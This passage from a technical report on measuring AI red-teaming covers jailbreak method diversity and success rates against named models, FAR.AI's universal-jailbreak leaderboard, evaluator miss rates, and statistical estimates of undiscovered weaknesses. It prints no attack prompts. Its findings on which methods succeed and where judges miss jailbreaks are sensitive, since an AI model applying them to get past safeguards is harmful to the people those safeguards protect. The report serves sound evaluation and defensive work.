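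ADR can't be converted into an effective sample size, because it describes the text of attacks and not whether they succeed or fail together. Narrowing can still make a null result weaker evidence. Suppose a company runs 10,000 attempts against new safeguards, using an attacker that begins 85% of its prompts with the same words, and the safeguards recognise that opening. About 8,500 attempts would fail for the same reason, leaving 1,500 to test anything else. Some training methods add a reward for novelty to prevent narrowing.

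### Diversity scores by attack method

Wang and colleagues scored OpenRT's attack methods against GPT-5.2 for diversity, which they define as the average cosine distance between the embeddings of a method's successful prompts.

| Attack method | General approach | Diversity | Success rate on GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | Several AI agents develop attack programs | 0.820 | 99.0% |
| X-Teaming | Several AI agents plan a conversation | 0.795 | 75.5% |
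| PAIR | One model rewrites the prompt | 0.787 | 38.5% |
| HADES | Images | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm | 0.599 | 2.0% |
| Mousetrap | Nested logic | 0.174 | 97.5% |
| CipherChat | Encoded text | 0.055 | 14.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Search for varied prompts | below 0.001 | 0.5% |
| JOOD | Altered images | below 0.001 | 65.0% |

An attack can have a high success rate even when its prompts vary little. Mousetrap succeeded on 195 of the 200 requests with very similar prompts. A developer who fixed the weakness they exploited might block most of the 195 at once, so the count is weak evidence of how many separate weaknesses GPT-5.2 has.

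Rainbow Teaming's score is surprising because its designers built the method to find diverse attacks. The way the score is calculated may explain it. A success rate of 0.5% on 200 requests is a single success, which leaves no pair of prompts to compare. The formula then divides zero by zero, and a program might record the result as zero.

However, HADES has a diversity score of 0.604 but no successes in the table of success rates. Wang and colleagues must have calculated its score from something other than those successes, perhaps from all the prompts or from a different run. If they did the same for Rainbow Teaming, its near-zero score would mean that OpenRT's version of the method really did produce almost identical prompts, as they say it did, and the fault would probably lie in the implementation. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 73.5% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or 147 prompts,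 and calculating the diversity of those prompts would help to settle the matter.

JOOD succeeded on 130 requests, so a shortage of successes can't explain its result. It attacks through images, and the text that accompanies them may hardly change from one request to the next. A measure based only on text would not capture any variety in the images.

OpenRT's scores are not comparable with Tava's. Tava compared attacks on the same request, whereas OpenRT's formula compares successful prompts across the whole list of requests. A prompt about fraud and one about weapons will differ in meaning even if the same template produced both, so part of a high score may reflect the variety of the requests. Tava and OpenRT also used different embedding models. Tava's untrained attacker had an average distance of just over 0.2, which looks low beside OpenRT's scores but was measured on a different scale.

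### Using several attacker models

Attacker models from different developers often behave alike, so running the same exercise with several of them may be only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so a team that picks the strongest model from each developer may get less variety than it expects.

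Language models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising outcomes cause part of the correlation in both groups, because they make everyone wrong in the same direction.

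Writing an attack is an open-ended task, so research on open-ended answers is probably the closest comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses embeddings to compare models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, with 50 answers per prompt from each of a range of models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which reviews this research, describes different models' answers as strikingly similar. It also cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were substantially more alike than people's.

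These studies measured errors and answers, so they don't give the correlation between two attackers' results against the same safeguards. To see the effect of a moderate correlation, suppose each of two attacker models has a 50% chance of finding a bypass in a weak system. If their results are independent, both will miss it 25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.34, the figure for judges from different families in *SynthAVE*, both will miss it 34% of the time. With the same-family figure of 0.53, both will miss it 38% of the time. The second model helps in all three cases, since one model alone would miss the bypass half the time.

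Different attacker models still have a great deal in common if they use the same requests, instructions and judge. For example, if the judge can't recognise a certain kind of bypass, replacing the attacker model won't reveal it. A company running a second automated exercise would probably learn more by changing the instructions and judge as well as the attacker model, although it would then be harder to tell which change affected the results.

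## Estimating the effective number of attempts from test data

A developer can estimate ρ from the log of a red-team exercise if some of the attempts succeeded. The log has to record who made each attempt, in which session, with which tools and strategy, and whether it worked.

### From a log of attempts to an upper bound

The developer first has to state the question, because it determines the clusters. The clusters are testers if the question is about the next attacker, and strategy families if it is about untried attacks. If an exercise has only one cluster, as when a single language model wrote every attack, the developer can't estimate ρ for that kind of cluster because there is no second cluster to compare with the first.

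Grouping attempts by strategy requires labels. Two people can label a sample of attempts separately and compare their answers. They shouldn't know which attempts succeeded, since someone who knows that two attempts worked may be more likely to see the same idea in both. Grouping attempts by their embeddings is quicker but may separate two wordings of one idea.

Suppose ten testers make 50 attempts each on a chatbot, with 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 12 successes (assumed figures). The overall success rate is 30 out of 500, or 6%. If the attempts were independent, the testers' success rates would still differ by chance, with a variance of about 0.06 × 0.94/50 = 0.00113. Their actual variance is 0.00507, which is 4.5 times as large. This ratio estimates the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so:

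ρ = (4.5 − 1)/49 ≈ 0.07

The 500 attempts have an effective sample size of about 111. Suppose the developer then strengthens the safeguards, and the same ten testers each make 500 attempts without a bypass. If the 5,000 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.06%. If ρ is still 0.07, the design effect is about 37, the effective sample size is 137, and the upper bound is 2.2%.

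That estimate of ρ depends heavily on the tester who succeeded 12 times. Without that tester, it falls to 0.011, and the bound for the second exercise falls to 0.4%. Ten testers are too few to estimate ρ precisely, so the developer should report the range. Repeating the calculation with broader and narrower strategy labels, and with sessions or tools as the clusters, would also show which choices change the answer.

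### Resampling testers and modelling strategies

Resampling testers gives a confidence interval without an explicit value for ρ. A program picks ten testers at random from the ten in the log, allowing repeats. It keeps all 50 attempts by each tester it picks and calculates the overall success rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points. Resampling individual attempts would give 1.1, because it would treat attempts by the same tester as independent.

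When testers have several sessions each, the program should still pick whole testers. The method is unreliable with few testers. The most successful tester in the example is missing from 35% of the resamples, which makes the results unstable. The method also fails when no attempt succeeds, because every resample has a success rate of zero and the interval runs from zero to zero.

Testers and strategies overlap, since one tester uses several strategies and several testers use the same one. A statistical model can include both:

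log-odds of success = average + tester effect + strategy effect

Fitting the model gives an estimate of how much the tester and strategy effects vary. If, for illustration, both effects have a standard deviation of 1 and the average success rate is 1%, successes are rare enough that the correlation between two attempts is about 0.01 × (e − 1), or 0.017, when they share only a tester or only a strategy, and about 0.01 × (e² − 1), or 0.064, when they share both. Attempts by one tester within one strategy are therefore much more redundant than that tester's attempts across different strategies.

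The model can separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of the tester only if each tester tries several strategies and several testers try each strategy. In the 2026 Gray Swan competition, one person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest template cluster. Those attacks alone can't show whether the template or the person's skill caused the successes.

### Substitutes for successes in a null result

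When no attempt succeeds, the developer must estimate ρ from other data. One option is to have the same testers attack a weaker safeguard, such as an older version or the current system with a filter switched off. The developer must then assume that successes cluster the same way on both systems, an assumption that can take more than one form.

In the example, the testers' underlying success rates on the weaker system have a standard deviation about equal to their mean. If the new safeguards cut everyone's success rate by the same factor, the relative differences between testers stay the same, but ρ falls almost in proportion to the average rate. If the rates also follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for skewed positive quantities, the bound for the 5,000 failures is about 0.07%, barely higher than the 0.06% for independent attempts.

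If ρ itself stays at 0.07, the bound is 2.2%. A constant ρ would make sense if the new safeguards defeated most testers completely but left a few who could still succeed fairly often. The two bounds differ by a factor of 30, and the null result fits either assumption. A developer who quotes only one bound should explain why the new safeguards would have had the effect on which that bound depends.

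Graded scores are another substitute. If a judge scores each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full help, the developer can analyze the variation between testers' average scores in the same way as the variation between their success rates. This assumes that attempts with similar scores would also tend to succeed or fail together. The assumption fails if, for example, one tester's prompts lead the chatbot to write longer refusals and the judge gives these slightly higher scores.

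Partial bypasses are closer to full ones. An attack might get past the input filter but not the output filter, or work on three requests out of eight. Using partial bypasses to estimate ρ assumes that the testers who achieve them are also the most likely to achieve full ones. This is doubtful when the layers work differently. A tester may easily get an encoded request past the input filter but have no idea how to get a harmful answer past the output filter.

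### The effective number of strategy families

Even without any successes, a developer can measure how evenly the attempts cover the strategy families. If p is the share of attempts in each family, the effective number of families is:

1/Σp²

Σp² is the chance that two attempts picked at random, with replacement, belong to the same family. For ten equally common families, Σp² is 0.1, so the effective number, 1/Σp², is ten. If one family has half of the attempts and the other nine divide the rest equally, Σp² is 0.25 + 9 × 0.0556² = 0.278, and the effective number is 3.6.

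Statisticians use the same formula for the effective sample size of a weighted average. Kurtz (2013), in *Local Log-linear Models for Capture-Recapture*, suggests that it may have come from Kish, who also named the design effect. The formula matches the result for clustered attempts when all attempts within a family succeed or fail together and different families are independent. If we instead assume a ρ of 0.1 within each family, 1,000 attempts divided as above have an effective sample size of about 35.

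The result can depend heavily on the labels. If a reviewer splits the largest family into five equal ones, the effective number rises from 3.6 to 12.9. Merging the nine small families into three lowers it only to 3.0. The labels for the most common attacks therefore need the most care. The measure also doesn't account for families that nobody tried, and it can't show whether testers tried each family they did try hard enough to find a version that works.

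### FAR.AI's correction for overlapping techniques

In July 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test that corrects for similar attacks without sorting them into families. It builds attacks from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request. The others modify the attack, for example by adding a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. Each combination is called a variant, and more than 100 million are possible.

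The test used 1,000 random variants and 500 that one experienced red-teamer specified by hand. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about equally. Each variant was first tried on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least four requests in an area, it was tried on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, it was tried on the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues called a variant a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

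| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues also estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak, and did not want ten near-copies to count as ten separate weaknesses. They define the overlap between two variants as the number of techniques that both use, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. Techniques common to every variant don't count. Each variant has a weight w, which is the estimated probability that it would pass a short screening test and a longer confirmation test. The effective number of working variants is:

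N = (Σw)²/(wᵀRw)

R is the table of overlaps between variants, where each variant's overlap with itself is 1. The denominator, wᵀRw, is the sum, over every ordered pair of variants, of the two weights times the overlap.

Suppose four variants each have a weight of 1. Three of them overlap by 0.8 with one another, and the fourth overlaps with none. The numerator is 16. The denominator is 4 for the variants paired with themselves plus 6 × 0.8 for the overlapping pairs, each counted in both orders, or 8.8 in total. The four variants therefore count as 16/8.8, or about 1.8, independent variants. Without any overlap they would count as 4, so the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak is multiplied by 4/1.8, or about 2.2.

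The formula is the design-effect calculation with a separate correlation for each pair, but it uses the overlap in techniques in place of the correlation between results, and the two can differ. Two variants that share a core strategy but none of their three additions have an overlap of only 1/7, or 0.14, while two that share all three additions but not the core strategy have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. If the core strategy matters most to whether an attack works, the formula ranks these pairs in the wrong order.

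Using N to adjust the cost also has a problem. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker tries variants in random order and stops at the first that works. If ten variants in a pool of 1,000 work, the attacker needs the same number of tries on average to find one, whether the ten are near-copies or unrelated. Their similarity still matters to a developer who wants to know how many weaknesses to fix, or to an attacker with a different pool of variants.

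Random and expert variants tended to succeed in the same combinations of model and area. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of the same weaknesses rather than finding new kinds. However, both sets used the same techniques, requests and judge, so some agreement was expected, and ten combinations is a small sample. The 0.93 compares average success rates, so it doesn't estimate ρ for individual attempts.

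The expert's choices still made a large difference. About 6% of random variants were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. A low success rate among random variants is therefore poor evidence that a skilled person would rarely succeed.

### What FAR.AI's null results can support

The correction for overlap does not apply to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because when no variant works, the weights are all zero and N is undefined (zero divided by zero). Timm and colleagues made the correction ignore failed variants so that a large pool of failures would not look like redundancy. For a null result, they replace the sum of the weights with the figure from the rule of three, which treats the variants as independent.

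They conclude, with 95% confidence, that finding a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. In their formula, the cost depends on a model's price per attempt and the number of tests per variant. That is hard to reconcile with their reporting the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where no variant succeeded, and for an attacker who skips the screening test.

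The null results support different bounds for different questions. The table assumes that the test would have recognised any universal jailbreak among its variants.

| Question about one of the two models | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all possible variants are universal jailbreaks? | 1,000 random variants | 0.3% |
| What share of the variants of one particular core strategy are? | about 43 random variants | 6.7% |
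| What share of this expert's variants would be? | 500 expert variants | 0.6% |
| What share of all core strategies can produce one? | 23 core strategies | 12% |
| Would another expert find one? | 1 expert | 95% |

The 0.3% needs no correction for overlap because the variants were random draws from the pool the question is about. However, 0.3% of 100 million is still 300,000 variants, all of which could belong to one core strategy.

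The 0.6% figure is less reliable because it treats the expert's 500 choices as independent draws from everything that person might have written, when the expert deliberately reused techniques that had worked well before.

The 12% bound depends on the assumptions that the 23 core strategies are a random sample of all strategies and that 65 variants are enough to show whether a strategy works. The first assumption is false, because Timm and colleagues selected accessible techniques, mostly from public sources that developers can also read. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The proportion of untried strategies that work could therefore be well above 12%.

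The null results also cover only universal jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to one of 36 technical cyber requests. The first stage alone produced 60,000 responses per model, but applying the rule of three to that number would be a claim about the rate of single harmful responses, which these null results do not cover.

The automated evaluator missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people identified in a sample of 600 responses. These errors matter more than usual because a universal jailbreak has to reach a 75% success rate. If the evaluator misses 23.6% of successes at random, an attack that works on 90% of requests will appear to work on only about 69%, and it would pass all three stages about one time in seven. Even an attack that worked on every request would pass only about two-thirds of the time. In biology the evaluator missed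 a third of the jailbreaks, so a perfect attack would usually fail the final stage.

The true miss rate for the whole test may be higher. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues chose a sample in which the evaluator had flagged about half of the responses. People found jailbreaks in 58 of the 206 unflagged responses (28%). Unflagged responses probably made up a much larger share of the full test. If the evaluator flagged 10% of all responses (an assumed figure) and was as accurate on both flagged and unflagged responses as in the sample, it would have missed about 72% of the jailbreaks.

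The miss rate is unknown for the two models with null results, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample included 200 random responses from related models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a jailbreak in the final labels, so they can't show how often the evaluator misses one. Reviewers had first marked five GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks but changed their minds on a second, blind reading. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect comparisons between models because the miss rates were similar, but they could compare those rates only for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still seem much harder to jailbreak with these techniques, given the hundreds of successes on Grok and Gemini.

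### The chance that the next attempt is something new

The Good–Turing estimate comes from Alan Turing's code-breaking work in the Second World War, which the statistician I. J. Good developed further. It uses attack families that have appeared only once to estimate how often new ones will appear:

chance that the next attempt belongs to a new family ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of families with exactly one attempt and n is the total number of attempts. If 12 families appear once among 1,000 attempts (assumed figures), the estimate is 1.2%. This is because, if one attempt were removed at random, there would be a 12 in 1,000 chance that its family did not appear among the other 999.

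Ecologists who survey a forest use rare species to estimate how many they have missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this idea to fuzzing, which tests software by generating huge numbers of inputs and looking for crashes. Böhme treated each path that an input takes through the software as a species and fuzzed an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which put the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path at about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

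No input had caused a crash. Böhme counts a crash as a new species, even on a familiar path, so the chance of finding any new species is at least as high as the chance of finding a new crash. He therefore uses the estimated chance of finding a new species as an upper bound on the remaining risk.

The method applies imperfectly to red teaming because a strategy family can fail many times and still contain a version that works. If testers use only one family and every attempt fails, the Good–Turing estimate is zero even after only a few attempts. The estimate is accurate on average over many exercises. But zero is not an upper bound on the chance of a bypass in this exercise, whereas the rule of three at least gives a bound above zero.

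The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how the prompts are sorted into families. If every prompt counts as its own family, each family appears once and the estimated chance that the next prompt belongs to a new family is 100%, while if all the prompts count as one family, it is zero. A developer who reports the estimate should publish the labelling rules and show the results for broader and narrower families.

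One attempt can also combine several strategies, which complicates the estimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes the same problem in software, where one unusual input can reach a large amount of new code. In its hypothetical example, the 100th input raises the number of code elements seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing this by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one such element, which gives 3 out of 100. In their experiments on real software, this reduced the median error to a fifth.

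In red teaming, the developer can use the same method to allow for clustering by tester. The developer counts the testers who used at least one family that nobody else used, then divides by the total number of testers. For example, if 8 of 50 testers did so, the estimated chance that the next tester will use a new family is about 16%. Repeated use of a family by one person does not affect this estimate. The estimate assumes that the next tester comes from the same population as the others. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states a similar limit for fuzzing, where the estimate covers only attackers who have similar or fewer resources and whose tools are no more efficient.

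### Adaptive bias

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the probability of each family stays the same throughout a test. Modern fuzzers break this assumption because they save inputs that reach new code and generate more inputs like them. Böhme found in 2018 that the estimates worked reasonably well anyway and improved as testing continued.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for testing without feedback "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk when a fuzzer adapts. The chance of finding a particular error increases as the fuzzer learns, so its earlier results predict the next one poorly. An engineer might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety that the standard estimate suggests.

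Human testers adapt too, and they can make the estimate fall without learning anything about new families. Suppose a team makes 200 exploratory attempts and finds 12 families that each appear once, which gives an estimate of 6%. It then uses 800 more attempts to refine one promising idea from another family. The estimate drops to 1.2% only because the team stopped exploring. Another attacker who starts fresh may be about as likely as before to try something new.

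Adaptive bias also affects estimates of the total number of families. The commonly used Chao1 formula adds approximately f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of families that appear exactly once and exactly twice. For example, if testers have found 30 families, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice, the estimated total is 42.

Böhme's week of fuzzing shows how much such an estimate can change. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths and the formula gave an estimated total of about 6,400, which was probably too high. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 5,200, which was too low, because the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week.

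One proposed remedy is to wait before estimating until as many species have appeared once as have appeared twice, when feedback is thought to make little difference. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), published before there were any results, describes a plan to test this by running fuzzers with and without feedback and checking whether the estimates agree at that point. A red team could make a similar comparison by asking some testers to write all their attacks before seeing any responses.

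### Capture–recapture

When two teams find weaknesses in the same system, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many exist. The method comes from wildlife biology. Researchers catch and tag some animals, release them, and later check how many in a second catch have tags. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, mention software faults among its other uses. The simplest version, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, is:

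total ≈ n₁ × n₂/n₁₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weaknesses the two teams found, and n₁₂ is the number that both found. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the weaknesses the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses, and the estimated total is 20. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four undiscovered.

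The formula is biased for small samples. Berenberg and Bagrow use an alternative that gives a total of 21.8 for the same figures, with a standard deviation of 5.3, so there might easily be 10 undiscovered weaknesses.

Shared sources make the estimate too low because they lead both teams to the same weaknesses. Suppose the system has 40 weaknesses, and a public list reveals five of them to both teams. Working independently, one team finds seven of the remaining 35 and the other finds five. The expected overlap among these is 7 × 5/35 = 1. With that overlap, the teams again have 12 and 10 finds, with 6 in common, and the formula again gives 20, half the true number.

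If the developer knows which weaknesses came from the public list, it can leave them out of both counts. The formula then gives 7 × 5/1 = 35 for the rest, and adding the public five gives the correct total of 40. However, an estimate based on an overlap of one is unreliable. If the teams had shared two of the remaining weaknesses, the estimated total would have been 22.5. If they had shared none, the formula would have given no estimate, because it divides by the overlap.

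An analyst can't tell from two teams' lists of weaknesses whether the teams were independent. The lists provide only three counts: weaknesses that only the first team found, that only the second found, and that both found. Kurtz explains that a model can estimate no more quantities than there are counts, and the model for independent teams already has three to estimate. Three teams provide seven counts, which are enough to estimate the dependence between each pair if the analyst assumes no further dependence involving all three.

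Some weaknesses are also easier to find than others, which lowers the estimated total even if the teams never share a source. Both teams find the easy ones, and the large overlap makes the search look nearly complete. Analysts can reduce this bias by estimating the total separately for groups of similar weaknesses, such as those in each risk area, but red teams seldom find enough weaknesses in each group for the overlap to be useful.

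Matching mistakes can push the estimate the other way. If reviewers recognise only four of the six shared weaknesses in the first example because the teams described the other two differently, the estimate rises from 20 to 30. Berenberg and Bagrow had a similar problem with short written descriptions of causes and effects, and merged those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95. For red-team reports, a more direct check is to fix one team's weakness and see whether the other team's attack still works.

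## Designs that make attempts less alike

A developer can also try to reduce correlation before a test starts by deciding who attacks the system, which methods they use, and how much they know about one another's results. Software engineers tried something similar decades ago. They had separate teams write versions of the same program, ran the versions side by side and took the majority answer, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) contrasts the natural variation between teams that work separately with forced diversity, in which managers make the teams work differently, for example by giving them different programming languages.

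### Separate teams and shared mistakes

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

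Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once.

Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected versions from both universities. Four of the 27 programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the common mistakes. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

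Some supporters of multi-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that, in the study's data, majority votes among three versions were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, although some trios did worse than some single programs. The extra versions therefore improved reliability on average, but correlation made the improvement smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently.

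### Why independent testers miss the same weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a mathematical explanation. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programs tend to fail on the same ones even if their authors never influence each other. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two independently written programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is:

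probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the answer for independent failures. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

In red teaming, a weakness replaces the input, a tester replaces the program, and θ is the chance that the tester misses the weakness. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied a closely related model to methods of finding faults in a single program and found that many of the results still hold.

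Suppose each tester finds half of a system's weaknesses with probability 0.5 each and the other half with probability 0.01 each (assumed figures). The chance of missing a weakness, θ, is then 0.5 for the first half and 0.99 for the second, with a mean of 0.745 and a variance of 0.245², or 0.06. Two testers both miss 0.745² + 0.06, or 61.5%, of the weaknesses, compared with 55.5% if their misses were independent. Ten testers together miss 45%, compared with 5% if their misses were independent. The ten find nearly all the easy weaknesses and about a tenth of the hard ones.

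Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions produced by different methods. Each method then has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance. If one tester finds easy what the other finds hard, the covariance is negative. In the example, two testers with exactly opposite strengths have a covariance of −0.06, and together they miss only 49.5% of the weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller concluded that forced diversity could, in theory, do better than independence.

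| Team | Weaknesses that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| Two testers with the same strengths | 61.5% |
| Two testers, as predicted by independence | 55.5% |
| Two testers with opposite strengths | 49.5% |
| Ten testers with the same strengths | 45% |
| Nine with the same strengths, one with the opposite | 23% |
| Ten testers, as predicted by independence | 5% |
| Five testers of each kind | 3% |

Replacing one tester in ten cuts the missed weaknesses by about half. A replacement who is less skilled than the others can also help. Suppose the new tester finds only 20% of the weaknesses that the others find hard, and 1% of the rest. In a team of two, this person is a worse choice than a second ordinary tester, since the pair would miss 64%. In a team of ten, replacing an ordinary tester with this person lowers the share missed from 45% to 37%.

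Developers don't know in advance which weaknesses a new system has or how hard each is to find, so they can't recruit testers with exactly opposite strengths. Practical designs instead rely on guesses about what makes testers' strengths differ.

### Assigning strategy families

The most direct design gives each tester particular strategy families to work on. Suppose there are 20 families and that, without instructions, each attempt is equally likely to belong to any of them. When testers have covered k families, the next attempt has a (20 − k)/20 chance of covering a new one, so the next new family takes 20/(20 − k) attempts on average. The average total is:

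20 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 72

With assigned families, 20 attempts are enough. The first 20 attempts without assignment would cover only about 13 families on average.

One attempt is weak evidence about a family, however. If each family needs at least 20 attempts, assignment requires 400 and random choice about 585, so the saving is proportionally much smaller. Assignment helps more when testers prefer some families to others. If a family attracts only 0.5% of attempts (another assumed figure), testers who choose freely will need 4,000 attempts, on average, to try it 20 times.

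FAR.AI used an even split of this kind in its leaderboard test. The design is easy to run, but testers may have to work on families they are bad at, and they lose the freedom to pursue a promising idea from another family. The list also contains only families that its author knows. To check whether the list is too short, a developer can leave part of the budget unassigned and see how often testers come up with something that isn't on it.

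### How many attempts each tester should make

A new tester usually costs much more than another attempt by someone already on the team, because of recruitment, contracts and training. Let C be the cost of adding a tester and c the cost of an attempt. A budget B pays for B/(C + cm) testers who make m attempts each. By the design-effect formula, the variance of the estimated success rate is then proportional to:

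(C + cm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m

When m is small, the developer spends most of the budget on recruitment. When m is large, most of it goes on attempts that repeat what the tester has already shown. The variance is lowest at:

m = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If we assume that hiring a tester costs as much as 100 attempts and that ρ is 0.1, the best number of attempts per tester is √(100 × 9), or 30. With a budget equal to the cost of 15,600 attempts, the developer could hire 52 testers for 200 attempts each, or 120 testers for 30 each. The first plan produces 10,400 attempts with an effective sample size of 498, while the second produces 3,600 attempts with an effective sample size of 923.

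The number of attempts per tester doesn't have to be exact. With either 15 or 60, the same budget would give an effective sample size of about 848, only 8% below the maximum. An error in ρ matters more, since a true value of 0.01 would raise the best number of attempts per tester to about 100.

The formula finds the most precise estimate of an average success rate, which is a different goal from finding a bypass. It also doesn't account for learning within a session. If the first ten versions of an idea always fail, 120 testers who each try three ideas ten times will find nothing. A developer worried about persistent attackers should therefore let some testers continue much longer than the formula recommends.

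### Automated search for quality and diversity

Assignment is easier to enforce with automated attackers. Quality-diversity algorithms keep the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall, usually in a grid with one cell per kind. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to training attacker models. Its grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 categories of harm, such as violent crime and privacy, and 11 attack styles, such as role play, slang and technical jargon.

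The method, QDRT, trains four copies of a small language model, GPT-2, and assigns each copy some of the 11 styles. At each step, a copy receives a category and a style and writes an attack. Its reward is the product of three scores from judge models: the probability that the response belongs to the requested category, the probability that the attack has the requested style, and the harmfulness of the response. An attack that works but has the wrong style therefore gets a low reward. The program stores past attacks separately for each cell, so one successful style can't displace the others. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles, giving each copy those it produces most readily.

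Wang and colleagues compared QDRT with two other ways of training an attacker, REINFORCE and GFlowNets. REINFORCE mainly rewards the attacker for eliciting harmful responses, while GFlowNets trains it to produce attacks in proportion to their reward, which preserves more variety. The table shows the share of the 154 cells that each method filled against three open-weight models.

| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
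|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Starting model trained to write for a named category and style | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

REINFORCE ended with lower coverage than the model it started from, the same narrowing that Tava observed. More surprisingly, teaching the model to follow a request for a category and style, before any reward training, gave at least as much coverage as GFlowNets (second row). Much of QDRT's advantage may therefore come from assigning categories and styles.

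A cell counts as filled if it contains any attack of the right kind, even one that failed. Wang and colleagues therefore also added up the highest harmfulness score in each cell. On Llama, QDRT scored 102.2 out of a possible 154 and GFlowNets scored 80.2. Dividing by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets. QDRT's average was slightly lower on Gemma and slightly higher on Qwen, so it mainly found more kinds of attack rather than stronger ones.

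The extra variety did not require more queries to the models. Because the four attackers could train in parallel, QDRT took about 48 hours, compared with 112 for the other methods. In a test on Gemma, increasing the number of attackers from two to eight raised coverage only from 96% to 98% of cells.

The same judge, Llama Guard 3, scored harmfulness during training and in the final results, so the attackers may have learned to exploit its errors. Wang and colleagues had another model relabel the attack styles, and QDRT still came first. They kept the original harmfulness scores, so this check could not detect false successes. Each attack was also a single question with no prior conversation.

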